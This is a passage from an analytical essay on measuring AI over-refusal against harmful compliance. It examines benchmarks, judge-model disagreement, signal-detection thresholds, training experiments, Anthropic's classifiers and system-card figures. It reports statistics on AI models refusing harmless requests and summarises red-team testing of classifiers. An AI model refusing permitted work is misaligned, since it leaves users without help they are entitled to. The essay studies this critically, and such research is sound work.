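| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 3.32% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.38% | 0.00% | 6.62% | 0.03% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 17.08% | 0.05% |
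| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% | 8.61% | 0.11% |

On OR-Bench, harmful compliance fell and over-refusal rose from Qwen-1.5 to Qwen-2, so the change could be partly due to a lower threshold for refusing. From Qwen-1.5 to Qwen-2.5, harmful compliance fell from about 28 of the 655 harmful requests to one, while over-refusal stayed almost the same. The test could have shown a rise in over-refusal, because other models refused up to 41% of its harmless requests. Qwen-2.5 therefore seems better than Qwen-1.5 at telling harmful from harmless requests, provided that the labels are right and Qwen-2.5 had not trained on the test.

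Llama's results depend on the test. Between Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, over-refusal fell by almost two-thirds on OR-Bench but rose on ToxiGen. Harmful compliance was so close to zero on both tests that it could hardly have fallen. A developer who published only the OR-Bench figures could claim fewer false alarms at nearly the same safety, while a critic could use the ToxiGen figures to claim that false alarms had increased.

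XSTest has the same ceiling problem. Of the 22 models in the audit's main table, which include both judges, 11 show no harmful compliance on XSTest. The test has only 200 unsafe requests, so a model with no failures could still comply with up to about 1.5% of such requests, and a model that became slightly more willing to answer might show no change.

A request written to look borderline may not lie near a model's refusal threshold, so the model has to be tested to find out. Gondil's collection includes 100 requests meant to be borderline, but the models refused only 0.3% of them, compared with 57% of those meant to be "likely harmful".

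### Two judges, two harmful-compliance rates

Al Hasan and Biswas used two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, to judge the responses. The over-refusal rates measured with the two judges had a correlation of 0.990, but the harmful-compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful responses was 0.11% with the Llama judge and 1.12% with the Qwen judge.

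Rates near zero vary little, which can lower the correlation between judges. But a tenfold difference for one model is still a real disagreement, and far larger than many of the gains developers report. The judges differed most on responses that contained disclaimers or gave only indirect assistance. In such responses, a change in a model's style could look like a change in safety.

One of the researchers checked 50 XSTest cases on which the judges disagreed, reportedly siding with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. These counts can't both be right, because a person can agree with at most one judge in each case, so they should total no more than 50. The paper's appendix also reports perfect agreement between the judges on XSTest, which conflicts with there being any disagreements to check. The check therefore doesn't show which judge to trust.

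The XSTest rates may also have been calculated with the wrong denominator. All of them are multiples of 1/450, which suggests that they were divided by all 450 requests in the test instead of by the 250 safe or 200 unsafe ones. If so, every XSTest rate above zero is too low. Llama-2-7B would have refused 44 safe requests, or 17.6%, not the 9.8% in the table, and DeepSeek-R1-7B would have given harmful responses to 28% of unsafe requests, not 12.4%.

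### Why a correlation across models can't settle the trade-off

Across the 21 models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance on OR-Bench was −0.03. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two failures are practically independent, with no predictable trade-off. The correlation does show that a model's refusal rate is a poor guide to its safety, but because it compares different models, it can't show what would happen if a developer made one model refuse more readily.

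Models differ in both discrimination and threshold. Better discrimination lowers both error rates, which pushes the correlation up, while a different threshold raises one and lowers the other, which pushes it down. Four imaginary models show how the two effects can cancel out:

| Model | d' | c | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, quick to refuse | 1 | −0.5 | 15.9% | 50.0% |
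| Weak, slow to refuse | 1 | 0.5 | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| Strong, quick to refuse | 3 | −0.5 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Strong, slow to refuse | 3 | 0.5 | 15.9% | 2.3% |

Across the four, the correlation between the two error rates is −0.08, even though lowering one rate within a single model always raises the other. For example, moving the weak model's threshold from the first row to the second reduces false alarms and increases misses by 34 points each.

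The published correlation also depends heavily on one model. Airavata, a small model from India, refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's harmless requests and still gave harmful responses to 11.7% of the harmful ones. Among the other 20 models, the correlation is −0.40, just short of statistical significance.

To measure a trade-off, researchers have to vary one model's refusal threshold while keeping the requests the same. Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts came close to doing this, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. Their result is compatible with a near-zero correlation between the two refusal rates across models.

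### Training that moves the threshold and training that doesn't

Dong and colleagues directly compared changes in discrimination with changes in threshold, using a test called FlipAct. Its 1,880 questions describe a physical situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and ask whether using the tool is wise. The questions aren't about harmful requests, but their advantage over most safety tests is that a fixed rule calculates each answer from what the tool does, along with a score for how much closer the tool brings the room to normal. The slope of a model's "yes" answers against this score measures its discrimination, and the point where the fitted curve crosses 50% measures its threshold.

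Of the 21 models whose thresholds the test could estimate well, 18 were too reluctant to say yes. Two same-size releases of Mistral-Small-24B were on opposite sides of the correct threshold, at +2.18 and −1.10. A developer can therefore change a model's readiness to act between releases without making it larger.

The researchers then trained four models in two ways. In the first, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that made "yes" more likely, and trained a copy to imitate the model with that push applied. In the second, they trained the model on the correct answers. They tested both on questions whose situations and tools had not appeared in training:

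| Model | Slope before | Slope after imitation | Slope after correct answers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after imitation | Accuracy after correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 60% | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | 65% | 70% | 83% |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | 59% | 61% | 83% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | 59% | 62% | 79% |

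Imitation training raised accuracy for all four models because all four had started out too cautious. Their discrimination did not change significantly. The same training moved the threshold on six other tests. Balanced accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had started out too cautious, and fell or hardly changed where it was already too ready to act. AUC stayed within 0.02 of its old value on the five tests where it could be calculated.

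Training on correct answers produced a real and much larger gain, but only on FlipAct. On the other tests, d' rose for some models and fell for others, and training on shuffled labels produced similar changes. The models had learned to handle new tools in FlipAct's question format, but their judgment about when to act had not improved more generally.

The same doubt applies to *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026). Yin trained a model with 14 billion parameters to refuse to act on causal claims that the evidence didn't support. Correct refusals rose from 10 of 40 flawed claims to all 40, while false refusals fell from 25 of 281 sound claims (8.9%) to 3 (1.1%). Shifting the threshold can't produce both changes, and by the usual formulas d' rises from about 0.7 to more than 4.

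However, 276 of the 281 sound claims came from the same kind of material as the training data. The model accepted the other five, but five cases are too few to rule out a false-refusal rate as high as 45%. The result shows that training can improve both error rates on familiar material, but it is little evidence about claims from other kinds of material.

The two rates also came from different raters. Model sessions rated the correct refusals without being told which version had written each response, while an automatic judge counted the false ones. The same judge had provided the reward during training, so the model had been trained to score well with it. The judge was unreliable elsewhere, giving one deliberately mistrained version 56% for correct refusals when the model sessions gave it 5%. Yin had two model sessions recheck 18 of the trained model's responses to sound claims, and one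 session found no false refusals while the other found one. No human experts rated the responses.

It is also unclear how much the reward contributed. Training on example answers alone had already produced 40 correct refusals out of 40, so the later reward training could not raise the score on this test.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic, which develops Claude, published both kinds of error rate for its Constitutional Classifiers. These separate models monitor requests and answers and block help with dangerous weapons. Their training data comes from written rules about what to allow and restrict.

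*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Claude model with classifiers refused over 95% of harmful attempts kept out of training, compared with 14% without them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. To catch as many harmful attempts by adding random refusals, the model without classifiers would have had to refuse about 94% of the requests it otherwise answered. The classifiers therefore clearly distinguish the test's harmful attempts from ordinary traffic.

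Ordinary traffic is the right sample for estimating how many users the classifiers will inconvenience, but it contains few borderline requests, such as chemistry homework that resembles a question about weapons. Suppose 1 conversation in 100 is about chemistry and all the extra refusals fall there. The classifiers would then block 38% of chemistry conversations while raising the overall refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Measuring how often they block harmless scientific requests would take a separate sample of such requests.

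The paper's best-known result also comes from a different system. Testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to defeat an early prototype, and none found one approach that reliably got detailed answers to most of the ten target questions. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this prototype refused far more often than later versions. The 0.38-point figure comes from a later version, for which they report automated tests. The paper therefore doesn't show that any one system had both the prototype's resistance to human testers and the later version's low refusal rate.

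Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a successor flagged 0.05% of live traffic. That would mean 500 flags per million conversations, compared with 3,800 extra refusals from the earlier increase. Some of the flagged conversations may have been harmful, so the false-alarm rate could be lower than 0.05%.

They also compared three systems by how often human testers found a serious failure, defined as an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight harmful questions. To keep the false-alarm rates comparable, they set the older system and the first new design to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The second new design uses a classifier that needs little computing power to pick out suspicious exchanges, which a more accurate classifier then checks. They set the more accurate classifier to flag 0.1%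 of WildChat when used alone.

| System | Serious failures | Test queries | Failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| New design, one stage | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| New design, two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |

The failure rate roughly halved, but chance could explain the difference. Together, the new designs had 7 failures in 795,000 queries. If the true rates were equal and every query were independent, a split at least this favourable to the new designs would occur about 8% of the time. But one tester may send thousands of related queries, which makes the evidence weaker.

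Other differences limit the comparison. The older and newer systems protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because resistance depends mainly on the classifiers. The tests of the two-stage system also used different target questions and payments to testers. Flagged traffic fell sharply, and the tests showed no sign of weaker protection. To show that protection improved, the researchers would need to run the old and new classifiers on the same stored attacks, including some they had not used to develop either one.

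### Figures in system cards

Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards report how often the model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Unlike a simple refusal rate, the first figure counts safe help as a success.

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) reports that the harmless-response rate rose from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 to 98.76% for Opus 4.1, and concludes that the newer model refuses harmful requests more reliably. A lower threshold for refusing could also produce this result, so judging whether discrimination improved requires the card's separate table of refusals on harmless requests. Even detecting the rise in the harmless-response rate with 80% power takes about 1,400 harmful requests per model, if each model gets a separate random sample.

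*Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on that model's card, reports that Opus 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.78% of harmful requests and calls the test saturated. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The commentary rightly treats this refusal rate as the real test. If Opus 4.5 had become more cautious, the harmless requests could show an increase in mistaken refusals, but the score on harmful requests had almost no room to improve. The rise in refusals is hard to establish, however, since distinguishing 0.13% from 0.23% takes about 28,000 independent harmless requests per model.

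The figures for Claude Mythos Preview moved the other way. According to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of its card, the two models compare as follows:

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 0.71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 0.06% |

This looks like a higher threshold, perhaps with some gain in discrimination. If we treat a harmless response as a hit, d' (discrimination) rises from 4.9 to 5.3 and c (the threshold) from 0 to 0.6. But if the ROC curve has a slope of about 0.5 in z-coordinates, the low end of the range that Swets found, the old curve passes through the new point, so a higher threshold alone could explain the change. The likelihood ratios don't settle the question either, because a refusal is now stronger evidence of harm, but an answer is weaker evidence of harmlessness.

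Nearly all of the decline came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, a new category with at most about 7% of the test's weight. Mythos Preview failed on more than 25% of these requests and Opus 4.6 on less than 5%. The card would have shown far fewer false refusals at nearly the same safety if Anthropic had left the category out, and a decline of nearly three points if the category had been twice as large. Neither total would describe a general change in the model's caution. It would be more useful to compare failures on harmful drug questions with refusals of harmless ones, such as questions about prescriptions.

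Later cards describe the same mixture of changes. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious programming requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A lower threshold for refusing could explain both changes. In July, Anthropic said Opus 5 combined a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests with some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model. This suggests a real improvement if the harmful requests were hard enough to reveal a decline in harmless responses.

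In September, Anthropic said it had chosen a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's classifiers because the model was better at hacking, and that this would block some harmless uses. The classifiers still produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though they were more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. A lower threshold for blocking may be a sensible response to a more dangerous model. To tell whether the classifiers themselves improved, an outsider would need to know what share of harmful requests the old and new versions each block when both are set to interrupt the same share of legitimate security work.
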